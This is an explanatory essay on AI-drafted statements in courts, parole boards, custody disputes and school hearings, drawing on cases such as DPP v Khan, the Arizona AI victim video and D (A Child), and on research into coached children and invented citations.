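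There was also little other evidence of remorse, so a convincing letter might have helped, but these letters did not. Win had offered reparation but had saved nothing towards it in the months since her guilty pleas. Lee said her client was off drugs and thinking more clearly.

### Why easy letters lose their value

A letter is evidence of remorse only if people who are sorry are more likely to produce it than people who are not. As an invented example, suppose half of all defendants are sorry, and 90% of those give the judge a good letter, compared with 45% of the rest. The chance that the writer of a good letter is sorry is then 67%. If everyone has a chatbot and the shares rise to 95% and 85%, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% for all defendants.

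This also hurts sincere defendants, because a letter that would once have persuaded the judge no longer does. They can regain some of that persuasiveness by including details a chatbot could not have supplied. Suppose the father in the custody dispute pleads guilty to shoving his former partner's brother at a handover. An assistant asked for a letter of remorse might write that he takes full responsibility and deeply regrets the pain he has caused, which could apply to any defendant. If he wrote the letter himself, he might say, "I'd had four cans before I drove over. My daughter was on the step and she saw me do it."

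His own version is more convincing, partly because the judge can check some of it and partly because it doesn't flatter him. But it also admits that he drank before driving, so a lawyer would probably tell him to cut the first sentence. The most believable letter can be legally risky, and an assistant that encourages candour without mentioning the risk could seriously harm him.

### Character references and *DPP v Khan*

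Defendants often give the judge references from relatives, friends and employers. The leading case on AI in these references is *DPP v Khan* (2024), from the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory. Majad Khan and two others had arranged to buy $63,600 worth of e-cigarettes and paid with envelopes of paper made to look like cash. Khan pleaded guilty and submitted several references, including one from his brother.

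According to the Law Society Journal's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom*, the brother's reference said that he had known Khan "personally and professionally for an extended period". Justice Mossop remarked that a brother would be expected to mention the family relationship. The reference also contained lengthy praise for Khan's "proactive attitude towards cleaning", his aversion to disorder and his efforts to keep streets and driveways clean. The judge accepted that Khan might well be committed to cleanliness, but thought such repetitive, unspecific praise strongly suggested the use of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

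Khan's lawyer said the brother had used computer translation. Justice Mossop considered this undesirable too, because automated translation may lose subtleties of language. He said it was inappropriate to use a language model for personal references, because courts then struggle to decide how much weight to give the facts and opinions in them. He gave the brother's reference little weight and said lawyers should ask whether AI or translation software helped produce a reference, according to SemantisAI's *DPP v Khan [2024] ACTSC 19*. Khan received a suspended prison sentence and a fine.

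If the reference was a translation, the obvious way to show it was to produce the brother's original text. He also seems to have had better material than the driveways. The judge took into account that Khan helped to care for his mother, and a description of one ordinary week of that care, even in clumsy English, would have been more useful than the paragraph on cleaning.

*Khan* shows the practical problem with AI references. A reference is worth reading mainly because its writer knows the defendant, and generic praise hides that knowledge. The decision does not forbid AI references outright, but neighbouring New South Wales has since banned them.

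### What parole boards mean by insight

Parole is release from prison, under conditions, before a sentence ends. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, surveyed the 35 US states whose boards have general discretion to grant it and found eight that don't allow lawyers at hearings. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas, applicants can't attend a hearing, and the board decides from the file. A written statement may then be the only thing the board receives in the applicant's own words.

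Boards often say they are looking for "insight", meaning that prisoners understand why they committed the crime and what has changed in them since. Young and Chimowitz (2022) studied how California's board judges remorse, and Büschken and colleagues summarise what they found. Board members looked for four things:

- The applicant accepts that the justice system's purpose is to find the truth.
- The applicant traces the crime to a personal failing.
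- The applicant can describe how the state helped to make them a new person.
- The applicant has absorbed the moral reasoning behind imprisonment.

A man who says he was in the wrong place at the wrong time fails the second test, but one who says he wanted the money and didn't care who got hurt may pass. These tests measure agreement with the authorities as well as personal change. A prisoner who matured a great deal in prison but credits a cellmate may do badly on the third test, and someone who did not commit the crime can't honestly pass the second.

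An AI assistant could write a statement that meets all four tests for any prisoner and any crime. If the applicant attends a hearing, the board can ask about the statement, and he may have trouble explaining failings that someone else described for him. Rewriting can also damage a good statement. When van Nuenen had language models rewrite personal stories, the new versions gave fewer explicit reasons for what had happened, and reasons are a large part of insight.

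### How language relates to parole decisions

Büschken and colleagues collected recordings of 1,659 parole hearings held in Nevada and Kentucky between 2017 and 2021. The average hearing lasted about 12 minutes, and the applicant spoke about 700 words. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to rate the applicants' words on ten-point scales for remorse, evasiveness, coherence and other qualities. They then tested how well these ratings helped predict whether the board granted parole, after allowing for age, race, sex, type of crime, the official risk assessment and the length of the hearing.

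Five research assistants checked 40 hearings for remorse and agreed with the model on all but one. But the researchers drew those hearings from groups the model rated high or low, so the check is less informative about applicants it rated in the middle.

The table shows how much the chance of parole changed with each additional point on a scale, according to the fullest version of the analysis.

| Quality of the applicant's speech | Change in chance of parole, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
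|---|---|---|
| Coherence | +4.7 | Yes |
| Remorse | +3.7 | Yes |
| Regret about what prison cost the applicant | +3.0 | Yes |
| Evasiveness | −1.7 | Yes |
| Distancing, such as blaming others | −1.8 | Yes |
| Asking for forgiveness | −1.5 | No |
| Grammatical correctness | −0.4 | No |
| Fluency | −0.2 | No |

Including speech in the model raised its explanatory power from 0.153 to 0.205, on a scale where zero means no better than guessing from the overall parole rate. (The paper's results table gives the starting figure as 0.159.) Most of the gain came from the ratings of remorse, evasion and similar qualities. Language still mattered much less than the risk assessment, where one step towards higher risk lowered the chance of parole by about 25 percentage points.

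Grammar and sentence flow are the easiest things for an AI assistant to improve, but neither had a detectable link with release. Coherence was linked with release, so applicants may gain more from help organising their thoughts. The result for self-centred regret is odd, because the researchers had treated it as a sign that a person had not changed.

The study is observational, so it can't show that sounding remorseful causes a board to grant parole. Applicants who sound remorseful may also have done more to earn release in ways the data did not record. The study also concerns speech, and a board may treat a letter that someone had months to prepare differently from an answer given on the spot.

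By contrast, an earlier study by Young and colleagues (2015) of 754 California hearings for prisoners serving life sentences found that expressed remorse had no significant effect, as Büschken and colleagues acknowledge. The coders recorded only whether an applicant had expressed remorse. If nearly everyone facing a board says sorry, a yes-or-no measure can hardly separate those who succeed from those who fail, while a ten-point scale might. The two studies also covered different states and prisoners, so their results may differ for more than one reason. Neither study supports telling a prisoner that a more remorseful letter will get him released.

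### How a human advocate helps with a parole letter

The repeated drafting that the VOLS guide recommends takes months. The lawyer accepts the case five or six months before the parole interview, and the client starts on her statement three or four months before it. They have at least three or four calls. The lawyer asks open questions, lets the client answer without interruption and notes her reflections in her own words. When they go over a draft, the lawyer considers how the board might read it but tries not to discourage her from telling the truth.

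Remorse is often the hardest part of a statement. Criminal lawyers told many clients not to apologise, but now they have to. Others acted under pressure from an abusive partner or don't remember everything they did. The guide aims for the version that is "closest to their truth". For example, a woman may not regret something she did in self-defence. Her lawyer might ask whether she could say instead that she has learned to recognise a dangerous relationship, or that she should have left sooner.

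VOLS says that the board wants a simple story of wrongdoing, regret and rehabilitation, and that a client's real story is unlikely to fit it. The woman in the example may write that she should have left sooner because her lawyer suggested it, but she has weeks to decide whether she believes it, and she can refuse. A prisoner's sister can get a finished parole letter from a chatbot within a minute, without her brother having to consider whether he believes what it says.

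Lawyers following the guide also collect evidence outside the statement, including disciplinary records, course certificates, letters of support and proof of housing or a job. In a sample packet that VOLS assembled from several real ones, the client writes that she works in the prison's discipline office, a post that requires a good disciplinary record. Because that fact can be checked, it supports a claim of change better than a paragraph about personal growth.

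New York's prison service keeps a bank of apology letters to victims, and VOLS warns that a letter that arrives just before the parole interview could look insincere. The lawyer can't attend the interview, which lasts 10 to 20 minutes, so the lawyer and client rehearse it once or twice. The client may bring her statement, but she should avoid sounding scripted.

### A dead man's statement in Arizona

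Victims and their families also make personal statements at sentencing. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing what she wanted to tell the court, but got stuck when she sat down to write. Kim (2025) reports in *After an Arizona man was shot* that Wales kept hearing in her head what her brother would say.

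She wrote that down, and her family used AI to make a video of Pelkey speaking the words. She played it at the sentencing in May 2025. The script began with a disclosure that AI had recreated him from his picture and voice. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the script also called the video "a true representation" of who he was. In the video, Pelkey's likeness told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

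CBS News reported that Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI." Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum sentence, and Lang had received nearly 50 letters from relatives and friends. He imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter.

On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos families show at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing.

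*AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises the judges' reasons. They accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the AI likeness too unreliable, because it presented what his sister imagined as if it came from him. Telling the court that it was artificial did not fix this. They could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but Judge Lang had called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart, and they found that his reliance on it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Horcasitas won even though his failure to object at the time had made his appeal harder.

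Wales stands by the video, saying that "Chris’ sentiment does not change" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). She may be right about what he would have felt, but she could have told the judge so in her own name. He would then have known he was hearing a sister's view of her brother.

Win's letters raise a milder version of this problem, because Win was alive and could adopt the words as her own and answer the judge's questions about them. But the Arizona ruling suggests that disclosure has limits here too. Even if a note disclosed that AI had helped write an apology, the judge would still not know whether the writer was sorry.

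### Fairness to people who write badly

Lee's argument for Win was about fairness. Letters of remorse have always favoured people who write well or can pay someone who does, and it would be strange to punish the others for using a free tool. *'Privileged' sex offender who tried to rape friend gets discount* (Harris, 2026) reports that in 2025 an Auckland judge gave a discount for "genuine remorse" to Luca Richards, a company director from a "privileged background" who had contested a charge of assault with intent to commit rape and lost at trial. The case doesn't show that his background earned him the discount, but judging remorse means judging character, and people generally find that easier when the person talks as they do.

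In the simplest analysis by Büschken and colleagues, Black applicants were about 7 percentage points less likely than comparable white applicants to get parole. Once the researchers took speech into account, the gap fell to less than 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Boards may therefore be responding partly to differences in how people talk. The researchers accept that their coherence rating may reflect education, class and race, so boards that seem to reward clear thinking may partly be rewarding schooling.

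Yet a chatbot can't give everyone the advantage that good writers used to have, because that advantage depended on good letters being fairly rare. Once they are common, judges stop relying on them, as Judge Gilbert did, and look at conduct instead. This is fairer in some ways, because a prisoner can keep a clean record or agree to meet a victim without writing well. But other proof of remorse costs money. Jones could afford $10,000 for charity and had seen a clinical psychologist, while Win had saved nothing. If AI makes letters worthless, defendants with neither money nor education may lose a form of evidence they could offer for free.

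The case for AI help is therefore stronger when the assistant asks the defendant about what he did and puts his answers in order. A defendant who struggles to write may have a great deal to say that his bad spelling would have hidden from the judge. If the assistant also supplies the regret, the judge can't tell from the letter whether he feels it. The defendant may not notice that the regret came from the assistant, particularly if he is sorry and the assistant has put it better than he could. He can check by telling someone what he is sorry for, without the chat or the letter in front of him.

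## Custody hearings and school discipline

A defendant who sends a judge an AI-written apology mainly risks a harsher sentence for himself. In a custody dispute or a school hearing, an adult often speaks for a child, or through one, and the child is the one who may have to move house or lose a school place.

### How a family court learns what a child wants

When separated parents in England and Wales can't agree where their daughter should live, the judge must consider her "ascertainable wishes and feelings" in light of her age and understanding. Rayden Solicitors' *A child's wishes and feelings in court proceedings* explains that these come first on the statutory checklist but do not decide the case.

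Judges usually learn about a child's wishes from a social worker, most commonly through a report from Cafcass, the service that advises England's family courts, according to the law firm The Family Law Company (2017). The social worker talks to both parents, and to the child if she is old enough. The report sometimes includes a letter from the child. *Information to help and support young people*, from Cafcass Cymru, the Welsh equivalent, says an adviser can help with this letter but warns that parents will see the report. Younger children can draw a picture instead, according to the Welsh Government's *My parents are separating*.

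In some cases the court asks Cafcass for a children's guardian, a social worker who gets to know the child and speaks to the judge for her. An older child who disagrees with the guardian may be able to instruct a solicitor, and Child Protection Resource cites a 2018 case in which a 14-year-old did. A child can also ask to meet the judge, who decides whether to agree, as New Law Journal's *Judge meets the child* (2017) explains. The meeting is a chance for the child to feel heard, and judges are not supposed to use it to gather evidence.

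Cafcass Cymru's *Eight things to know about children's participation in the family court* (2023) reports that children had not realised they could write to or meet the judge. Most had not chosen when, where or how they talked to their adviser, because their parents usually decided.

Yet judges do take such letters seriously. In *Mother v Father* (2024), four children aged 9 to 14 did not want to see their mother and wanted the case to end. The judge limited her to monthly emails and barred her from applying again for three years without permission, according to Family Law Café. Simkins' *Judges writing to children in Family proceedings* reproduces the reply, in which the judge thanked the children for writing and said "I heard loud and clear".

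### Why judges distrust a letter that a parent helped to write

A child's statement can reflect a parent's wishes even when nobody has told the child what to say. In *Re A* (2017), a 14-year-old boy, whom the judge called Sam, asked to move to Scandinavia with his father. Sam gave evidence briefly, and each parent submitted five questions for the judge to ask him. Mr Justice Peter Jackson refused the application in a judgment written as an open letter to Sam. He wrote that Sam had not seemed to see his own future in Scandinavia and had been doing his best to be loyal to his dad.

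The judge could form that impression because he had watched Sam answer questions. A judge can't question a letter, or tell from it whether a parent sat beside the child, suggested a word or dictated the whole thing. An AI assistant makes this worse, because it can write a convincing letter in a child's voice for a parent who has never asked the child anything.

But some children reject a parent because that parent frightened or hurt them. If judges treated every hostile letter as coached, they would ignore these children, who have the most to fear. In December 2024 the Family Justice Council, which advises on family justice in England and Wales, published guidance on children's "unexplained" refusal to see a parent and on claims that the other parent turned them against that parent.

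### How well adults can spot a coached child

Children vary a lot in how easily an adult can lead them. In the experiment reported in *Lie for Me*, 54 children watched a chemist do a magic show. None said unprompted that the chemist had broken a test tube, but 34 did when an interviewer bluntly asked them to say so. A week later, after hearing that the first interviewer had made mistakes, about a third of those 34 still stood by the accusation.

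Parents can plant false details in a child's account in subtle ways. The Department of Justice Canada describes an experiment by Poole and Lindsay (2001) in which children aged three to eight took part in science demonstrations. Their parents then read them a story that mixed true and false descriptions of what had happened. Many of the children later reported false events even in answer to open questions, so careful interviewing can't reliably undo what a parent has already suggested.

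Adults are poor at telling when children are lying. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a 2017 analysis by Gongola, Scurich and Quas, which combined 45 experiments with 7,893 adults and 1,858 children. The adults were right 54% of the time. They recognised 63.8% of true statements but only 47.5% of lies, which is no better than guessing. Professionals such as social workers, police officers and teachers did only slightly better than other people.

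Suppose adults with these success rates hear 100 children, 20 of whom are lying. They would disbelieve nine or ten of the liars and about 29 of the 80 truthful children, so three-quarters of the children they disbelieved would be telling the truth.

Coaching can make a lie more convincing. In *Detecting Children's Lies* (Warren, Dodd and colleagues, 2011), parents spent four days helping children invent a story about a serious injury, in two sessions a day of 10 to 20 minutes. University students then read transcripts of interviews with these children and with others. Of the students who read a coached lie, 74% believed it, but students did no better than chance with accounts of real injuries, so the coached lies were more convincing than the true accounts. Only eight children were in the coached group, so a few gifted storytellers could have raised the figure.

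*Adults’ detection of deception in children* (Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues, 2015) was a larger study, with 1,074 student judges and interviews with 96 children. Parents coached half of the truthful children and half of the liars.

| Age of child | Result |
|---|---|
| 5–7 | Adults detected lies at better than chance, coached or not |
| 8–10 | Adults were more likely to believe coached accounts, true or false |
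| 11–14 | Adults were worse at detecting lies if a parent had coached the child |

The students were also more confident when they judged coached accounts. But Gongola and colleagues found no significant effect of coaching across the experiments they combined. Many of those experiments asked only yes-or-no questions and lasted seconds, so rehearsal had little chance to make a difference. Four days of preparation is closer to what happens in a custody dispute.

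Cross-examination does not reliably correct for coaching. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, it got more of the coached children to tell the truth than repeating the original questions did, but it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations.

All these studies tested accounts of events about which the researchers knew the truth. They are useful when a child says that her father hit her, but a child writing to the judge often says only where she wants to live. If months of her mother's remarks have persuaded her that weekends with her father are boring, she is not lying when she says so. Lie detection could not help in that case, and it may not even be clear which wish is her own.

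### When a father writes about what his daughter wants

Suppose the father in the earlier example tells an assistant, "she said she hates it at her mums". If he asks it to improve the sentence, it might write, "My daughter has consistently expressed that she does not feel safe at her mother's home." The daughter said this once, and she didn't say she felt unsafe. The new sentence could lead to an investigation of her mother.

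The assistant should ask the father what his daughter said, when she said it, and what he had said just before. If he asked her, "You don't like it at Mum's, do you?", his statement should include the question. The judge can then decide how much weight to give her answer, and the Cafcass officer can ask her about it separately.

The rest of his statement should sound like him. Pink Tape's *Lawyer v AI [2025] PT (Fam)* (2025), from an English family barrister's blog, advises parents not to let AI "improve" their evidence and calls a parent's unique voice a "secret weapon". This is a practitioner's view, but it fits the own-words rule. Following it also avoids the problem in *M v F* (2026). According to julia507's account in *AI in the family courts*, a witness in that case answered long questions about AI help, and the judge still wasn't clear how the statement had been written.

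A father preparing for a custody hearing might ask an AI assistant for questions to put to his daughter beforehand. The assistant should advise against this, even if the questions are neutral. She knows which answer would please him, and interviewing her gives the other side a reason to distrust everything she says afterwards.

### A parent who wants a letter in the child's voice

Suppose he types: "write a letter to the judge from my daughter, shes 8, saying she wants more weekends with me. put some spelling mistakes in". The assistant should refuse, even if she really does want more weekends and even if the letter is only a draft for her to copy out. The letter would present his words as evidence of her wishes, and the spelling mistakes are meant to hide who wrote it.

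The letter could also hurt her. A social worker may ask her about it, and she would have to defend sentences she did not write or reveal that her father wrote them. *Writing to children* (2026), a guide for judges from the Judiciary of England and Wales, suggests telling children that the judge made the decision and that they are not responsible for it. A child who has copied out her father's case may find that hard to believe.

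He can still tell the court in his own statement that she has asked for more time with him. The assistant can also help him write to the Cafcass officer to say that she would like to be heard, and can tell him that the officer can help her with a letter.

A harder case is a father who offers to type his daughter's letter to the judge while she talks. The letter is honest if he types every word, including that she likes her mum's new dog, and says at the top who typed it. The judge still can't know what he said to her before she began, so it would be better for her to dictate it to someone with no stake in the result.

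### A 13-year-old who wants to write to the judge

A child who asks on her own behalf should get a different answer. Suppose a 13-year-old types, "my mum and dad are in court about me. can u write to the judge that i want to live with my dad". The assistant should not assume that her father prompted the request. She may have nobody neutral to ask and may not know that courts accept letters from children.

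The AI can tell her that she is allowed to write, that a Cafcass worker can help and pass the letter on, and that the judge will listen but may decide something else. Before she writes, it should also tell her that her parents will probably see what she says. If that worries her, she should tell the worker first.

The assistant can then ask, "What would you like the judge to know?" She might answer, "its closer to school and i can see my friends. mum shouts but not all the time". Her answer is already most of a letter. The assistant can suggest an order or explain a word, but it should not change "mum shouts but not all the time" to "my mother is verbally abusive", or add reasons she has not given, even good ones.

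The judges' guide recommends quoting a child's own words when replying to her. If an AI assistant wrote her letter, the judge might thank her for phrases the assistant wrote. Young people who helped with the guide said an AI-written letter from a judge could make them feel disrespected and upset. The guide still accepts that AI could check whether children of a given age would understand a word, and a child could use it similarly.

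The assistant also needs to know whether the letter was her idea. Asking outright whether her dad is behind it carries the same risk as asking an abused partner. The assistant could instead tell her that she doesn't have to choose between her parents, and that she can write about what matters to her without saying where she wants to live. If she says someone is hurting her, the assistant should put her safety before the letter and direct her to emergency help or a service such as Childline. If the company's rules don't allow a 13-year-old to use the assistant, it can still tell her who can help.

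Little is known about how judges react when they learn that a child used AI. The research on coaching involved parents, and the young people behind the judges' guide were discussing letters they might receive.

### Pasting family papers into a chatbot

A parent who wants help understanding a Cafcass report may paste all of it into a public chatbot. Family proceedings are largely private, and the blog Pink Tape warns that sharing the report this way could count as publishing confidential information and therefore as contempt of court, which can lead to a fine or prison. Pink Tape has no objection to general questions, such as how the law treats contact with a child, but advises parents to ask nothing more specific.

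This is a blog's cautious advice rather than a ruling. English rules let a parent discuss a case confidentially with another person to get advice or support, but the rules were written with people in mind, and a company's chatbot may not qualify. The blog also assumes that a public chatbot will store whatever a parent enters and use it later. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction* is more exact, noting that data practices differ between AI systems and even between versions of the same system.

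The Australian rules are also clearer. Communicating to the public an account of family proceedings that identifies a party, a witness or a child is a crime there. The direction also restricts entering subpoenaed or disclosed documents into AI tools, on much the same terms as the New South Wales practice note. In *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)* (2025), the court said a father's use of AI to write his appeal documents had the potential to breach the publication ban.

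Confidentiality can also protect people's physical safety. Legal Aid NSW tells parents not to upload documents containing a protected home address or medical records to an open AI tool. A mother who has moved to escape a violent partner may upload her court file, forgetting that her new address is on the first page.

The father can describe his own memories of the handover to an assistant without names, addresses or schools, and keep other people's reports out of the chat. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a detailed story can identify a family without naming anyone. The strictest advice would rule out describing the handover to an assistant at all, which is more than most parents will accept. The father should also assume that the other side may read the chat. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* warns of this after an American court held in February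 2026 that a defendant's material from a public AI tool was not privileged.

### *Re B* and the judge's AI summaries

Judges in England and Wales have a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and in *Re B* (2026) Judge Hesford used it to explain a ruling to two parents. The case concerned a girl, now two, who had suffered a severe skull fracture as a baby. Both parents had learning difficulties. A psychologist put the mother's reading age at about 11 and the father's at about 8 or slightly below.

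The judge found that one of the parents had caused the injury but could not say which, and the injury was not proved to be deliberate. She attached two shorter versions of the judgment, one in simple prose and the other in bullet points with emoji. Copilot produced both entirely from the full text when prompted to simplify and summarise it. The parents' intermediaries, who help people communicate in court, could use these versions in discussions. All the advocates agreed that the versions were "immensely useful".

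The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice, thought this might be the first case of its kind and welcomed it. Judges had written simplified judgments before, but without AI. The charity stressed that a human needs to check the results.

Comparing the versions supports that advice. Both summaries say that the girl "has contact with her parents", but the full judgment says that her father's contact was suspended while the authorities investigated his alleged online communications with a child. The prose summary says she might return to her parents or live "somewhere else", but leaves out that the council wanted her adopted without direct contact. The bullet-point summary says the judge did not find either parent "definitely guilty", although a family court doesn't decide guilt.

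The parents had lawyers and intermediaries who could correct these points, and a plain summary with some faults probably served them better than a long judgment they couldn't read. The summary was also safer than AI-written evidence, because the full judgment remained the official text and anyone could check the summary against it. A parent without a lawyer who pasted a judgment into a public chatbot would not have the secure system or anyone to spot the mistakes.

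### When fluent writing helps a controlling parent

An abused parent may write badly because she is frightened or exhausted. An AI assistant can help her put a dozen incidents in date order, but it will do the same for the man who abused her. An article in Solicitors Journal warns that a polished position statement can make a controlling parent's allegations look respectable, and that judges may find it harder to see a pattern of behaviour behind sophisticated documents. The article gives no data on how often this happens. It also points out that when neither parent has a lawyer, the one who is better with technology gains an advantage.

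Some parents benefit from AI help. Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife, both without lawyers, took their custody dispute to the US Supreme Court. He used ChatGPT to help write his filings, and Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that he won an order there from Justice Sotomayor. But bad AI documents can harm a child even if nobody means them to. Lisa Edmunds, a barrister writing about *D (A Child)*, the 2025 appeal with the nonexistent citations, notes that such mistakes delay decisions about children.

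The Australian direction forbids using AI in a way that amounts to family violence or litigation abuse, which includes harassing another person through the court process. Judges can apply this rule afterwards, but an AI assistant hears from only one parent and can't tell whether that parent is using its help for abuse.

An assistant can at least avoid supplying labels. If a father writes that his former partner checked his phone twice, the assistant should not call this "coercive control", and if he writes that his child refused one visit, it should not call that "parental alienation". It can ask for dates, exact words and anything that doesn't fit the account. A controlling parent can invent dates too, but the other parent and the judge can check a date more easily than a label.

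### The right to be heard at school

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by students in Columbus, Ohio, whose public schools had suspended them for up to ten days without a hearing. One of them, Dwight Lopez, said he had been a bystander when other students damaged a lunchroom. The Court held, five to four, that a school must tell students what it accuses them of and, if they deny it, explain its evidence and let them give their side.

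For a short suspension, the hearing can be a conversation minutes after the incident. The Court did not require schools to allow lawyers or cross-examination, but said that longer suspensions and expulsions might need more formal procedures. A boy in Lopez's position needs to explain where he was standing and what he saw. An assistant can help him prepare by asking what happened, but a polished essay about his character would be of little use.

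When a head teacher in England excludes a pupil under 18, the parents usually make the pupil's case to the school's governors. Like a father describing his daughter's wishes in a custody hearing, they are speaking for their child. A mother who writes that her son "acted purely in self-defence" probably did not see the incident. An assistant should help her separate what her son told her from her own argument that permanent exclusion is too harsh. Her son should also have the chance to speak for himself.

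Students at universities in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator once they have finished the university's own procedures. The Office can't overrule an academic judgement, such as a mark, but it can consider whether the university treated the student fairly. Its guidance expects the university to prove misconduct, normally on the balance of probabilities.

There is little evidence about AI-written statements in these hearings. Schools and universities hold most hearings in private and set their own rules, and the court rules on AI don't apply to them. Rules against cheating usually cover work that a student submits for marks, not appeal letters. But a false statement in an appeal can be a separate offence, whoever drafted it.

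### A student accused of cheating with AI

Suppose a university accuses a student of using AI to write her essay, and she tells an assistant, "write my defence. say i never use ai for writing". If the assistant does as she asks, the letter's main claim will be false because AI wrote the letter. Even if she wrote every word of the essay herself, a panel that learns this will be less likely to believe her.

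The assistant should ask her how she wrote the essay before drafting anything. If she wrote it alone, her best evidence is probably her notes, early drafts and the document's version history, along with an offer to discuss the essay in person. Such records can also count against a student. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to undo its punishment of a student for using AI on a history project. The revision history showed about 52 minutes of work, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that do not exist.

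She might instead answer, "i wrote it but i got ai to fix my english". Whether this was cheating depends on the rules for that assignment, so she needs to find them before she admits or denies anything. If they allowed help with grammar, she can say exactly what she asked the AI to do and show the text before and after its edits. If they did not, claiming she "never used AI" would add a lie to what may have been a minor breach.

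If she says the AI wrote two of the paragraphs, the assistant should not write a denial. It can still help her ask for the evidence, check that the university followed its own procedure and argue that the proposed penalty is too severe, because someone who broke a rule is still entitled to a fair hearing. If she wants to apologize, the apology should come from her.

In each case she should write her own account of how she produced the essay, mistakes included. This also gives the panel a sample of her natural writing to compare with the essay. The assistant can help more with the argument, for example by explaining the rule and why a detector's score is only an estimate.

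She then has to decide whether to tell the panel that AI helped with the letter. If they ask, she must tell the truth. Disclosing it unprompted would keep her from looking evasive later, but some panel members may take any use of AI as a sign of guilt. The assistant does not know how that university's panels tend to react, but an adviser at the students' union may.

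## Legal arguments written for people without a lawyer

Courts are usually more relaxed about AI-written argument than AI-written testimony, because the judge and the other side can check an argument whoever wrote it. But the father signs his position statement, and he may be the person least able to judge it. A solicitor would notice if a trainee's draft was weak, while the father sees numbered paragraphs and confident references to case law. A case may not exist, or may be about something else. Even if all the citations are right, the claim may still be hopeless, and he is less likely to spot that because every case he looks up is real.

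A litigant who brings a hopeless case may face penalties. In English cases about children, each parent normally pays their own costs, but a judge can make a parent who has behaved unreasonably pay the other's. A judge can also label an application "totally without merit", and after two of these a litigant may need permission to make another application in the case. American judges can fine self-represented litigants, dismiss their claims or refuse to accept more papers from them without a judge's approval. A father who has brought a hopeless appeal may find it harder to return to court later, when he has a good reason to ask for more time with his daughter.

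### The 60-page complaint in *D (A Child)*

In the Court of Appeal case *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), a mother had used AI to help her write a 60-page attack on a judge's findings. The father of her young son had applied for contact with the boy, and she had accused the father of rape, harassment and other abuse. After a three-day hearing, District Judge Hatton found none of her twelve allegations proven as abuse or as a risk to the boy.

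In January 2025 she asked Hatton to recuse himself, or step down from the case. Her document went through his judgment passage by passage, and many of its criticisms began with the words "your judgment demonstrates bias". Some of the cases she cited were correct and appropriate, others did not support her point, and a few did not exist.

The reasoning in her argument was a worse problem than the citations. She cited the right case on apparent bias and correctly stated its test, which is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the judge was biased. But her complaints were mostly that Hatton had misread the evidence, and a judge doesn't show bias merely by disbelieving someone. The remedy for bad findings is an appeal, which she was already trying to bring.

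The document seemed to work at first. Three weeks later Hatton withdrew without hearing from the father or giving reasons, and in July a second judge set aside all the findings because of that withdrawal. That judge also dismissed the father's request for Hatton's reasons, labelling it totally without merit. In December the Court of Appeal restored the findings, at least for the time being, and removed that label. The judges' own mistakes caused much of this delay. But the mother had permission to appeal on two grounds that might have been good, and 13 months after the original findings no court had decided them.

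She had also filed a skeleton argument in the Court of Appeal that cited more nonexistent cases. It also relied on *Re B*, a real and well-known decision about the standard of proof in children's cases, for a claim that the father had damaged his credibility by ignoring correspondence. Checking that *Re B* existed would have reassured her, and she would have had to read the judgment to find that it did not support that claim.

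Lord Justice Baker found her use of AI "entirely understandable" and accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone. But he said that all parties, with or without lawyers, must make sure that the cases they cite are genuine and support their argument. Otherwise the other side and the court have to spend time and money finding the errors.

### Counting the invented citations

The problem of AI-invented citations became widely known in 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports more than 2,000 of these decisions worldwide, most involving people representing themselves.

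At the start of June 2026, the database listed 1,058 AI hallucination cases in the United States, about 60% of them involving self-represented litigants, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By 10 October it listed 2,184 cases in total, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The American count rose by more than three cases a day between those dates. If the 60% share held, about 900 of the American cases in October involved people without lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases at the end of October.

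Judges do not punish everyone on these lists. Charlotin records two neighbouring cases from November 2025. In one, a British tribunal referred a lawyer to the bar regulator over one invented case and four misdescribed ones. In the other, a self-represented litigant in Tennessee cited three invented cases and has no sanction listed. Two entries don't prove a pattern, but judges have an obvious reason to be gentler with someone who never trained as a lawyer.

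The totals include only cases in which a judge noticed a problem and wrote about it, so they don't measure how common invented citations are. They also leave out hopeless arguments with accurate citations. Such arguments may matter more as AI models improve, since a model that can search a law library should invent fewer cases but can still find real ones to support a bad claim.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

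On 4 March 2026 an American insurer, Nippon Life (2026), sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in Chicago. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT is to blame for many hopeless filings. No court has decided whether its allegations about ChatGPT are true.

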